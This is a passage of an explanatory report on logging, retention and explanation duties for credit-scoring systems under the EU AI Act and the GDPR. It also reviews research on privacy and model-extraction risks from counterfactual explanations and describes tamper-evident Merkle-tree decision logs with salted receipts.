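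The GDPR requires a controller to limit personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. This is a reason to leave the applicant's name, full address, payslip scans and employees' free-text remarks out of the log, since anyone who needs them can use the application number to find the loan file. If the model received only the joint income, the two salaries can also stay in that file. The card balance and limit should stay in the log so that a wrong limit is visible.

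Deciding whether to log where an applicant lives is harder. Refusals concentrated in one district could indicate discrimination, and the lender can't detect that pattern from a log without locations. But the log doesn't need a location in every entry, because an analyst could add districts from the loan files when testing for discrimination and delete them afterwards.

Ethnicity and health data should stay out of the log. The July amendment lets deployers as well as providers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. They must control and document access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. No other party may access the data, so a lender probably could not share estimates of applicants' race with an outside monitor, as Upstart did.

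Technical standards could eventually settle some of these choices. The international bodies ISO and IEC began drafting one on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, before the July amendment. Delays to standards in general helped cause the postponement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the standards, but the final text sets dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. A general logging standard would also have to suit hospitals and employers, so it is unlikely to specify whether lenders should record a card limit.

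### The six-month minimum and the rule for banks

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs that are under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

Lenders may have no detailed logs "under their control" if a software company runs the scorecard on its own servers and sends back only the result. They then depend on the company's retention period, so they should have each entry copied to them or agree a longer period in the contract.

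Six months is also short for the monitoring that Article 12 is meant to support. Many borrowers who default do so a year or more after they get the loan, and a provider that deleted all its logs after six months couldn't compare those defaults with its credit model's predictions. For approved loans, the "appropriate" period is therefore probably much longer than the minimum, although the provider could make the comparison with coded data. Monitoring is a weaker reason to keep a refused applicant's entry, because the provider never learns whether she would have repaid.

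Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, if that law regulates their internal governance. This applies to them as providers under the text of Article 19 published by Holistic AI, and as deployers under the European Commission's *Article 26*. The rule doesn't expressly remove the six-month minimum, so a bank would be wise to keep its logs for at least that long. A bank that complies with its governance rules also automatically meets the AI Act's duty to monitor how its system operates.

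The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that helps to write the rules for bank supervision, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025. It concentrated on credit scoring and found that the two sets of rules complement each other, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*:

| AI Act duty of deployers | Existing rules for banks and payment firms |
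|---|---|
| Monitor the system | identify, manage, monitor and report risks (Capital Requirements Directive) |
| Keep logs | keep records (Capital Requirements Regulation and the payment services directive, PSD2) |
| Report incidents | report major IT incidents (Digital Operational Resilience Act) |

This should save banks from building a second archive or reporting system. But complementary rules may still require different records. Capital rules are meant to keep banks solvent and mainly concern loans they have made, so they probably don't determine how long a bank must keep the log of a refusal. Lenders that aren't banks, such as a phone operator or shop that scores its customers, may fall outside the special rule and have only the six-month minimum to follow.

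### An applicant who complains in month nine

The GDPR also limits how long lenders may keep logs, because they may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than its purpose requires. As datenschutz notizen explains, the AI Act gives lenders a legal reason to keep logs for six months, so that period is easy to defend. To keep them longer, a lender needs its own justification.

The AI Act and the GDPR are circular on whether a lender must delete a log entry early. The Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't extend to data that a law requires the controller to keep. If an applicant asked in month two for her entry to be deleted, the sensible answer would be that the lender must keep it until month six, because otherwise anyone could remove the evidence of a fault by asking. A lender with a tamper-evident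 log also has to plan how it will delete entries.

Now suppose the applicant refused on 3 March 2028 complains on 20 November, in the ninth month, because she has learned that her card's real limit is $20,000. What the lender can check depends on who kept the log:

| Who kept the log | Until when | What remains in November |
|---|---|---|
| Software company that keeps it for the minimum period | 3 September 2028 | nothing, unless the lender has a copy |
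| Shop or other non-bank lender that does the same | 3 September 2028 | only what consumer credit law makes it keep |
| Bank that files logs with its loan records | as long as those records | the full entry |
| Lender or bureau in Germany | at least 3 March 2029 | the information needed to explain the score |

An American lender must keep a loan application for 25 months. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive sets no fixed period for such records, but a lender that deleted everything after six months, the AI Act's minimum, might still breach the directive. It would also struggle to respond if an applicant asked for an explanation in month nine, as she still can.

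It is probably best to keep different fields for different periods. After six months, the lender could delete error messages, technical timings and other details that it needs only to run the system. It could keep the inputs, versions, score, cut-off, result and reasons until the national time limits for likely claims have passed. Access to these could be limited to complaints staff, auditors and others with a specific need. The lender would then hold more personal data than a strict reading of storage limitation might favour, and a breach could expose it. But that principle protects the applicant, who gains little from the early deletion of the only record that could prove her claim.

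If she had complained in month five, the lender should have stopped the deletion at once. Neither Article 19 nor Article 26 expressly requires this, whereas American lenders must keep a file once they know of an investigation or lawsuit. The July amendment allows the AI Office, which enforces the Act for the Commission, to order companies to retain data. But this power covers only the systems the Office supervises, which generally don't include banks' credit-scoring systems.

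### Which authorities can open the log

Providers must give the competent authority access to the logs on request, and deployers must cooperate with that authority. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the authority is normally the bank's existing supervisor. The supervisor already knows the bank's models and records, but its main concern is usually whether the bank is sound. A wrongly refused loan costs the bank very little, so the supervisor may not prioritize an individual complaint.

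Under the July amendment, bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can also request the information they need for their work from the supervising authority. If the authority doesn't already have the information, it must obtain it from the provider or deployer without undue delay. An equality body investigating whether a bank refuses too many women could therefore examine the bank's logs through the bank's supervisor. The equality body also keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the bank directly.

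### What Article 86 lets applicants demand

Wendehorst and Dorffner see Article 86 as the AI Act's only real right for the people a system affects. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation if a deployer has made a decision about her based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording is "she considers", she doesn't have to prove, for example, that the lender discriminated against her.

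The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even if the software did not decide alone. According to a recital, the decision should rest mainly on the output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that any use likely to influence the result substantially should be enough. Otherwise Article 86 would add almost nothing to the GDPR, which the SCHUFA judgment had already extended to many scores. They also argue that a deployer can't avoid the duty by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task.

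The right applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. For most refused borrowers, this leaves little:

| Refusal | Explanation under other EU law | What Article 86 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a car loan | GDPR and consumer credit law | little or nothing |
| Employee refuses a car loan after seeing the score | consumer credit law | little or nothing |
| Software refuses a phone contract | GDPR | little or nothing |
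| Employee refuses a phone contract after seeing the operator's own score | probably none | an explanation, if the score mattered enough |

An article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc similarly argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. That is convincing for loans, but the last row of the table shows a gap in the GDPR right. Without Article 86, companies could exploit that gap by having an employee confirm every refusal.

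If the phone operator buys the score from a bureau instead, the customer may lose this right too, because the operator makes the decision but the bureau, not the operator, may be the system's deployer. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR with its SCHUFA judgment and might do the same here.

Article 86 doesn't mention logs. An operator could answer, "Our software gave you a low score because of two unpaid bills, and an employee refused the contract for that reason." That answer covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the customer would not get the log entry, the score or the date of the bills. She would have to use the GDPR's right of access to get her data, and complain to an authority to have someone compare the answer with the log.

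### When the duties start

The July amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the classification rules for Annex III systems and the duties of their providers and deployers from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponed provisions include Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26, whose wording on logs did not change, and the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting in a decision about them.

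The Act will apply to systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from then on. Scorecard 4.2, which the car lender was using in March 2026, could stay exempt for years if the lender left it unchanged. Moving the cut-off from 640 to 620 probably wouldn't change the design, while replacing the points table with a machine-learning model surely would. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on data from newer borrowers would. A company that updates its model as often as Upstart would probably lose the exemption soon, but the rule gives others a reason to launch new systems before the deadline and then leave them unchanged.

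Article 86 still appears to apply from 2 August 2026, because it isn't in the part of the Act that the amendment postponed. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* and the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) both gave that date. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies to check the date of each duty instead of assuming that every date has moved.

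An applicant refused credit in December 2026 probably can't rely on Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that makes credit scoring high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. She could argue that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. But the exemption for older systems is a second obstacle, since any system that refuses her in 2026 was in use before the deadline. Read literally, the exemption frees the lender from Article 86 as well as from the logging duties. A court might limit it to technical requirements, since a lender can explain a decision without redesigning its software. Until a court does so, the GDPR or, for a loan, the new consumer credit rules are a safer basis for her request.

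## Experiments on what explanations reveal about other applicants and the model

Lenders that resist fuller explanations often argue that they would expose other people's data or how the model works. In the EU, an authority or court has to weigh that argument case by case. Researchers have tested it in experiments since 2018 and found that the risk depends heavily on how the lender produces the explanation.

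The experiments concern the risks that an outsider might find out whose records the developer used to train the model, learn private facts about a real person, or copy the model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of such attacks, about half of them on copying. They concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and that no defence always works. Many of the studies used images or census records, so their success rates may not apply to lending.

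### Finding out who was in the training data

Whether someone's record is in the training data can itself be sensitive information. If a lender that specialises in people with bad debts trains its model on its own borrowers' records, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was used also learns that the neighbour borrowed there.

Attacks of this kind work because a model often fits its training records more closely than new ones. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to analyse the risk extensively. They studied explanations that list how strongly each input influenced a result. If the influences varied widely, the model's prediction was probably uncertain, which suggested that the record was not in the training data. How much the explanations revealed depended on the number of inputs and on how far the model had memorised its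 training data.

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) extended the attack to counterfactual explanations. Training tends to push the line between approval and refusal away from the training records, so a person in the training data may need a larger change to get approved than a similar person outside it. The attacker had one person's full data and one counterfactual for that person, knew how the lender had built its model, and could train comparison models on 5,000 other records. One of the datasets, HELOC, covers home equity lines of credit and has 23 characteristics per person.

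Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, repeated this distance attack on HELOC and added another. In the new attack, the attacker can't query the model but has 500 comparison records and about 2,000 counterfactuals that the model produced for other people. If unusually many of the counterfactuals resemble a person's record, that record was probably in the training data.

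| Attack on HELOC | Type of counterfactual | AUC | Training records found, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | any | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| Distance, Pawelczyk and colleagues | synthetic, designed to look realistic | 0.68 | 5.1% |
| Distance, Pawelczyk and colleagues | synthetic, smallest change | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Distance, Babaei and colleagues | synthetic, smallest change | 0.47 | 0.4% |
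| Collection, Babaei and colleagues | synthetic, smallest change | 0.50 | 0.9% |
| Collection, Babaei and colleagues | real training records | 0.53 | 4.7% |

The AUC is the probability that the attacker ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen other record. Even the best attack in the table is unreliable. If someone used it to check 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom were in the training data, they would correctly flag about 257 people and wrongly flag 950, so nearly four out of five flags would be false.

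The older result also looks less solid than it did in 2022. When Babaei and colleagues ran the distance attack on counterfactuals with the smallest change, it did no better than guessing. They did not test the realistic synthetic counterfactuals that had produced the 5.1%, so their result doesn't contradict that figure. For those realistic counterfactuals, however, people in the training data needed smaller changes than others, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Pawelczyk and colleagues think this is because software trained to produce realistic records tends to stay close to the records it was trained on. An attacker who didn't know which kind of software the lender used could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the distance.

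On their other two real datasets, about incomes and hospital patients, Pawelczyk and colleagues' attacks did little better than guessing. The much higher success rates in the literature come mostly from experiments on images. One attack reached an AUC of about 0.92 on a set of small photographs, but Oksuz and colleagues point out that a version that used no explanations also did much better than older attacks. In synthetic data, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the risk grew with the number of inputs, so a model with hundreds of inputs may reveal more than the four-factor scorecard in the worked application.

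### Learning facts about a real person

Some software finds a counterfactual by looking up the most similar person whom the model would approve. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) showed how the recipient of the explanation might identify that person. *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) gives the example of Lisa, a single 21-year-old in Brussels who earns $50,000. The lender refuses her a loan and explains that it would have approved her if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more.

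Lisa can apply these changes to her own details to get the profile of a single 24-year-old woman in Antwerp with an income of $60,000. If she knows that Fiona is the only woman of that age in that city in the lender's data, she learns Fiona's income and relationship status.

In a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, 83.7% had a unique combination of traits that Goethals assumed to be public, such as age, job and housing. In a census dataset of nearly 49,000 people, which had fewer such traits, the share was 3.2%. These are the shares of people whom an attacker could single out in principle. To do so in practice, the attacker would also need to know all those traits, know that the person was in the data, and receive a counterfactual based on that person's record.

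A synthetic counterfactual usually reveals less because it starts from the applicant's own record. In the worked application, the software could lower her card use from 85% to just under 50% and change nothing else. The result would still depend on what the model had learned from past borrowers, but it would not contain any of their incomes or ages.

However, synthetic counterfactuals aren't always safer. In data on criminal reoffending, Babaei and colleagues' attack was more successful with one synthetic method (an AUC of 0.69) than with real records (0.62). A synthetic counterfactual can also match a real person's record by accident. One method copies values from a real record, one at a time, until the model's output changes. It almost never reproduced a complete HELOC record, but in the reoffending data, which has only eight characteristics, each of its counterfactuals matched three training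 records on average.

An explanation can also expose its own recipient if someone else gets hold of it. Many lenders' explanation tools calculate Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs. For a linear score, the value for each input is:

contribution = weight × (her value − average value)

Suppose average card use is 45% and each additional percentage point lowers the score by 2 points. If a letter shows that an applicant's card use lowered her score by 80 points compared with the average, a reader who knows the weight and the average can work out that her card use was 40 percentage points higher, or 85%. Oksuz and colleagues report that one team proved this kind of exact reconstruction is possible for linear models, and that another recovered people's inputs, less precisely, from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. A third team inferred race or sex from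 explanations even when the model had used neither. Lenders should therefore protect explanation letters as carefully as the data they are based on, even if the letters contain only points.

### Copying the model

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied explanations that show how much a small change in each input would change the result. For a linear model, one such explanation contains every weight. Oksuz and colleagues report that a copy of a more complex model, which recognised handwritten digits, needed 10 explanations to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 plain answers. A lender is unlikely to send applicants a complete list of these effects, but a sentence such as "each percentage point of card use lowers your score by 2 points" would be one item from it.

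Counterfactuals are closer to what lenders might send. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, assumed an attacker could enter invented people into a model and get a decision and a counterfactual for each. The attacker then trained a copy of the model on these results. The counterfactuals helped because each one lies just across the line between the two outcomes, so the attacker needed fewer attempts to find that line.

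Oksuz and colleagues tested the attack on income, reoffending and credit card default data. On the income data, the copied model agreed with the original in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries, even though the attacker knew only how common each value was in the population. They report that an attacker who knew nothing about the population could also beat a conventional attack that used eight times as many plain answers. Giving each person several different counterfactuals, which is more helpful to applicants, made copying even easier.

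More recent work shows that some models can be reconstructed with far fewer queries. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single exact counterfactual can reveal the whole dividing line of a linear model. Whether one is enough depends on how the software measures the size of a change. With ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest route to approval changes every factor in proportion to its weight. If the counterfactual raises income by 2 units and lowers card use by 4, card use must weigh twice as much as income. The route ends on the dividing line, so it also reveals the cut-off.

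Other distance measures can produce a counterfactual that changes only one factor, as the sentence about card use in the worked application does. An attacker might then need one more counterfactual than there are factors. Otto and colleagues also assume exact answers and inputs that can take any value. In practice, lenders round the numbers in their letters, and a scorecard with bands isn't linear in the applicant's raw data. Even a perfect copy of the dividing line would show whom the lender approves but not the scale of its scores.

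### How many applicants would have to pool their records

Applicants could also copy a model by comparing what the lender told each of them. Suppose the score is a linear formula with d numerical factors:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The x values are an applicant's data. The weights and the starting value b are unknown, which makes d + 1 unknowns. Each record that shows the inputs and the total supplies one equation, so d + 1 records reveal the formula if none of them merely repeats information from the others. With two factors, three invented applicants are enough:

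| Applicant | Income | Card use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | 80% | 500 |
| B | $50,000 | 80% | 520 |
| C | $40,000 | 50% | 530 |

A and B differ only in income, so an extra $10,000 must add 20 points. A and C differ only in card use, so an extra 30 percentage points must subtract 30 points. The score is therefore 500 points, plus 2 for every $1,000 of income, minus 1 for every percentage point of card use. If C had instead earned $60,000 and used 80% of her limit, the three applicants would have learned nothing about the weight of card use.

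Showing the points for each factor makes copying the model much faster. Two applicants who differ on every factor could work out a linear formula with any number of factors by comparing their points one factor at a time.

The scorecard in the worked application uses bands rather than a linear formula. If each of its four characteristics has six bands, as few as six applicants could reconstruct the table from their points for each characteristic, as an earlier section explained. If the lender showed only totals, applicants would need at least 21 records, even if they already knew where each band began and ended. They would need one as a baseline and another for each of the five remaining bands of each characteristic.

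Applicants who saw their points would still know the borders between bands only roughly. If card use of 78% earned 55 points and 81% earned 40, they could conclude that the border lay somewhere between 78% and 81%. A counterfactual can reveal more about a border, since "less than half of your card limit" gives its exact position.

### OpenSCHUFA: 3,000 donated records and no formula

In February 2018 two German non-profits, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, tried this kind of pooling on a large scale. They launched OpenSCHUFA to work out how the credit bureau SCHUFA calculated its scores, and asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate them. People sent SCHUFA more than 8,000 requests in the first week, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *We crack the Schufa, the German credit scoring* (2018).

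By late November, people had sent about 30,000 requests to SCHUFA through the project but donated only about 3,000 records. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* reports that journalists from Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of these and stressed that the donors were not representative of the population.

The donated records showed that SCHUFA rated some people as higher risks although it had no negative information on them. It had at most three pieces of data on nearly a quarter of the donors. One person's scores differed by up to 10% between two versions of the same industry score, and companies could still buy the older version. Age, sex and frequent moves appeared to affect the scores, but the Open Knowledge Foundation could not tell by how much, or whether SCHUFA used them separately or in combination.

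Some people with no negative information received poor scores, and the foundation concluded from this that the algorithm was prone to error. That doesn't follow, because people with short or thin credit histories may default more often even if they have never missed a payment. To show an error, the campaigners would have needed to know who later repaid.

The campaigners never recovered the formula, although they had 3,000 records, far more than the d + 1 needed for a simple linear score. They didn't know whether the score was linear, and the records covered several industry scores and versions, which may have used different formulas. After the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, SCHUFA also gave individuals much less data than before, so the campaigners could not use later donations or fill the gaps in their sample. SCHUFA now publishes the points for the twelve criteria in its new score, which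 probably tells people more about that score than the campaign could learn about the old ones.

### One applicant with one explanation

Most of the attacks need much more than an ordinary applicant receives:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Possible with one explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance attack on training data | another person's data and counterfactual, thousands of similar records, knowledge of how the lender built the model | no, unless he has all the rest |
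| Collection attack on training data | hundreds or thousands of counterfactuals, 500 similar records | no |
| Identifying a person such as Fiona | a counterfactual based on her record, public facts about her | yes |
| Copying a complex model | around 1,000 invented applications, with a decision and a counterfactual for each | no |
| Copying a linear model | one exact counterfactual of a suitable type | yes, in theory |

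The risk to someone like Fiona is therefore the most realistic for individual letters. It is also the easiest to avoid, because the lender can stop using real people as examples. The theoretical attack on linear models matters less if the letter describes changing one factor at a time and rounds its figures.

Lenders have more reason to worry about online tools that tell visitors whether they are likely to be approved than about formal applications, which usually require proof of identity. A competitor could enter thousands of invented people into an online tool. But it could learn much of the same information without explanations, by changing one input at a time and checking whether the answer changes. Oksuz and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare each attack with what the same attacker could achieve without the explanation. By that standard, a lender that runs an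 unlimited eligibility checker does little to protect its model by withholding explanations from people it has refused.

### What the defences cost

**Synthetic examples.** On HELOC, Babaei and colleagues' attack did no better than guessing when synthetic counterfactuals replaced real records. The synthetic method with the smallest changes found no valid counterfactual for about 8% of people, while the method that used real records found one for everybody. When the synthetic method worked, it required much smaller changes, with an average distance from the person's own record of 0.07, compared with 0.84 for real records. Another synthetic method succeeded for everyone but required larger changes than real records did, with an average distance of 1.13. A lender could try the first synthetic method and use the second only when the first fails.

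**Coarser values.** If a lender does use real records, it can replace exact traits with ranges that fit several people. In Goethals's example, Lisa would read that she should be three to six years older, and the description would fit Fiona and two other women. But the model would reject half of the trait combinations that fit the description, so Lisa could follow the advice and still not get the loan.

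Goethals tested this on six datasets, with ranges wide enough to cover at least ten people. For the German credit data, the results were:

| | Ranges only in the explanations | Ranges throughout the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Detail lost in the public traits | 21% | 60% |
| Combinations that would lead to approval | 98.5% | 90.5% |

The first approach is clearly better, but Goethals found that it reduced the quality of explanations more for minority groups, because fewer people share their traits. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) gives a less favourable account of grouping people after the software has produced the counterfactuals, and found that this often made them far less valid. It favours ranges that the software uses from the start, which produced only valid counterfactuals on German credit data.

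Rounding can also slow down people who pool their records. If the lender rounded the scores of applicants A and B to the nearest 10, the true difference between them could be from 10 to 30 points, and $1,000 of income could be worth 1 to 3 points. With records from enough other applicants, the people pooling them could still narrow these ranges.

**Request limits.** Limiting the number of explanations per person has little effect on honest applicants, since most need only one for each refusal. It slows down copying of the model, but Aïvodji and colleagues' attack needs so few queries that it could look like normal use, and an attacker could spread the queries over several identities. The limit also doesn't stop people from collecting counterfactuals from many different applicants.

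**Differential privacy.** This technique adds carefully measured randomness, so that including or leaving out any one person's record makes little difference to the output. A parameter, ε, sets how much difference the software allows. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that if the software that produces the counterfactuals satisfies this condition, no attacker can identify training records with a balanced accuracy above:

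1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's accuracy on training records and its accuracy on other records. Guessing achieves 50%. The limit is about 55% if ε is 0.1, but 82% if ε is 1 and 98% if ε is 3. The guarantee is therefore strong only when ε is small, which requires a lot of randomness. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that the randomness can make the model less accurate and force refused applicants to make larger changes. They did not measure either effect on credit data.

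Differential privacy for the training data doesn't protect the applicant's own data in her letter, and a competitor can still copy the model. Some experiments have added noise to the explanations instead. According to Oksuz and colleagues, *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced leakage about training data by 46.5% to 95% on images, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. But another method, meant to prevent copying, changed the attackers' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

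Noise is a particularly awkward defence for lenders. If the noise moved "length of credit history" ahead of "card utilisation" in a letter, the applicant would receive the wrong main reason, which could breach both the American and the European rules on explanations. Openly omitting a detail is easier to reconcile with these rules than misreporting it.

### Gaming is a separate question

An applicant can game a model without copying the model or learning anything about other people. She only needs to know one factor that she can change without becoming more likely to repay. The attack studies don't measure this. Research on counterfactuals often excludes changes that nobody can make, such as a different race, but even a change that applicants can make may say nothing about their creditworthiness.

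A lender could test for gaming with its own repayment data. Suppose 8% of borrowers who score 645 default. The lender tells refused applicants how to reach that score, and some later reach it and get a loan. If about 8% of this group default too, their improvement was probably real. If 14% default, the score has become less reliable for people who followed the advice. That wouldn't quite prove gaming, because people who apply again after a refusal may need money more urgently than others. A better test would give the advice to a random half of refused applicants and compare how well the score predicts default among those in each half who later get a loan.

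Without such results, neither lenders nor their critics can show whether explanations in general lead to gaming. In the meantime, a lender can check a claimed income against payslips. It could also leave an easily manipulated factor out of its advice while still telling the applicant that it used the factor. Copying the model does make one kind of gaming worse, because a fraudster could test thousands of false applications on the copy and send the lender only the one most likely to succeed.

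## Logs that show tampering and let applicants check their own entry

A lender can protect other people's data by rounding its figures and using synthetic examples, but the applicant still can't tell whether the resulting explanation is true, which was the problem in the Austrian case. The lender also keeps the decision log, so it could rewrite an entry before anyone asks to see it. Cryptographers have designed logs that let outsiders detect such changes without reading every entry. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), Google's Chrome browser already relies on one to check the certificates that certain websites use to prove their identity.

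### From a single hash to a chain

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a record of any length into a 32-byte code. The same record always gives the same code, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different records with the same one. A lender that gives someone a record's code has committed to that record, because it can't later produce a different version that matches. This works only until someone breaks the function. SHA-1, an older function, seemed safe in 1995, but researchers broke it in 2017.

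The lender can link its entries by including each code in the next one. If H stands for the hash function:

code 1 = H(entry 1)

code 2 = H(code 1, entry 2)

code 3 = H(code 2, entry 3)

If the lender changes entry 1 in June, all three codes change, and anyone who noted code 3 in March can detect the change. But if nobody outside the lender has any of the codes, the lender can recalculate the whole chain without being detected.

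Chains are also slow to check, because comparing one old entry with the latest code requires data from every entry in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) report that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a log of 80 million events contains a randomly chosen event, while their own design needed about 3 kilobytes.

### Merkle trees and published roots

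The design builds on the Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979. The lender hashes each entry to produce a code, hashes those codes in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one code remains. This last code, called the root, depends on every entry.

Suppose a log has eight entries and the applicant's is the third. She has her own entry and the root, and the lender sends her three more codes:

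| Step | Code from the lender | What she calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the code of entry 3 |
| 2 | entry 4 | the code of entries 3–4 |
| 3 | entries 1–2 | the code of entries 1–4 |
| 4 | entries 5–8 | the root |

If her result matches the root, her entry is in the log. All she has learned about the other seven applicants is three codes. Each doubling of the log adds one code to this inclusion proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one entry among a million decisions needs about 20 codes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a chain, she would need half a million codes on average, or 16 megabytes.

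An auditor can also check that the lender has only added to the log. Suppose the lender published a root when the log had four entries and another when it had eight. The lender sends the auditor a single code for entries 5–8, which the auditor combines with the old root. If the lender has altered any of the first four entries, the result won't match the new root. Other log sizes may need more codes, but a log of one million entries never needs more than about 60, which take up just under 2 kilobytes.

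These checks fail if the lender shows the applicant one root and the auditor another, because the lender could then keep a false log just for that applicant. Crosby and Wallach therefore want anyone who receives a root to pass it on to auditors immediately, or the lender to publish each root where everyone sees the same one, such as in a newspaper. At least one auditor must be honest, and every root must have some chance of being audited.

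These logs take little computing power and little code. Their prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, so it could log a million decisions in under ten minutes. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added a log of this type to a directory of encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code.

### Why guessable data needs a salt

The lender can't safely give outsiders plain hashes of applicants' data. The scorecard in the worked application gives scores from 300 to 830, so anyone who saw the hash of the applicant's score could hash all 531 possible scores and find the match. Hashing several fields together isn't much safer. 200 possible incomes, 101 levels of card use, 40 lengths of credit history and 10 counts of missed payments make about eight million combinations, which a laptop can try in seconds.

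The remedy is to include a long random number, called a salt, which the lender keeps secret:

code = H(salt, field name, value)

An attacker would now also have to guess the salt, and a 32-byte salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which describes a format for records of tests on AI agents in a marketplace, addresses the same guessing problem for the highest price a buyer would pay. It uses a keyed hash, a closely related method, with a new 32-byte secret for each record. Auditors can open an encrypted file containing the hidden values, while the public sees only the codes.

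### A receipt for the worked application

The car lender could use such a log. When its software refuses application no. 1047 on 3 March 2026, it gives each field in the entry its own salt and code. It combines these codes into one code for the entry, adds that code to the tree and publishes the new root that evening. The notice of 4 March includes a receipt containing the entry's code, the roughly 20 codes that link it to the root, and the lender's digital signature.

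The receipt prevents the lender from changing its account later, without revealing the applicant's score or anything else about the decision. Suppose the original entry records no human override, but when the applicant complains that software alone refused her, the lender replies that an employee reviewed the case. If the lender has to open that field, it must produce a value and a salt that give the code in her receipt, and "reviewed by an employee" won't produce that code.

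Because each field has its own salt, the lender can open some fields and keep others closed:

| Field | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|
| Card balance and limit, credit history, missed payments | value and salt |
| Joint income | value and salt |
| Partner's income, staff number | code only |
| Points for each characteristic | code only, unless an authority or court orders more |
| Score, result, human override, reasons | value and salt |
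| Model version | value and salt |

The applicant can check every value in a later explanation against her receipt. The names of closed fields should stay visible, so that a lender that used her postcode can't hide this by leaving it out of its letter. But closing the field with her partner's income doesn't hide that income from her if the joint income is open, because she can subtract her own.

The closed fields are also useful to a data protection authority. When a lender claims secrecy and gives the disputed material to the authority, the applicant's receipt would let the authority check that it has the original entry rather than a version the lender prepared for it.

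An applicant in the United States usually can't see the entry, but she could keep the receipt. If she sued, her lawyer could compare it with the lender's file during discovery.

Two recent proposals include parts of this design. One, *Distance from the Truth* (2026), outlines a receipt for decisions about merchants. The receipt would list the source of each piece of evidence, when the firm retrieved it, which policy version applied, and which fields were unavailable. No lender is known to use it.

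*Mandato* (2026) describes a log for the actions of AI agents. It stores codes in place of sensitive values, so the operator can disclose the values later without keeping all the personal data in the log. In the full version, an approved outside service timestamps the roots. Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and similar services, courts must presume that records timestamped this way are intact. A lender might welcome that presumption as much as an applicant would, since it makes an accurate log more persuasive.

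### A log of lookups that each customer can read

The same methods could improve access logs. Even after the Pankki S ruling, customers have to rely on the bank's own list of lookups. *Distributed privacy-preserving transparency logging* (Pulls, Peeters and Wouters, 2013) and *Insynd* (Peeters and Pulls, 2015) present logs in which a company describes each use of a customer's data in an entry meant for that customer.

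In Insynd, the company can store the log with a cloud provider that nobody has to trust. The server can prove that an entry exists or doesn't exist, so a false claim that it found nothing would be exposed. A customer can disclose a single entry without giving up the long-term secret that opens the rest. For example, the car-loan applicant could show an authority the lookup of 9 June while keeping the others private. The log would still contain only the lookups that the lender recorded.

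### Answering an erasure request

If a lender removed an entry from the tree to comply with the right to erasure, the root would no longer match. The usual solution is to put only codes in the tree and keep the data and the salts in an ordinary database. To erase an entry, the lender deletes its data and salts but leaves its code in the tree, so every other applicant's proof still works. Each field or entry needs its own salt, because deleting one shared secret would make the entire log impossible to check.

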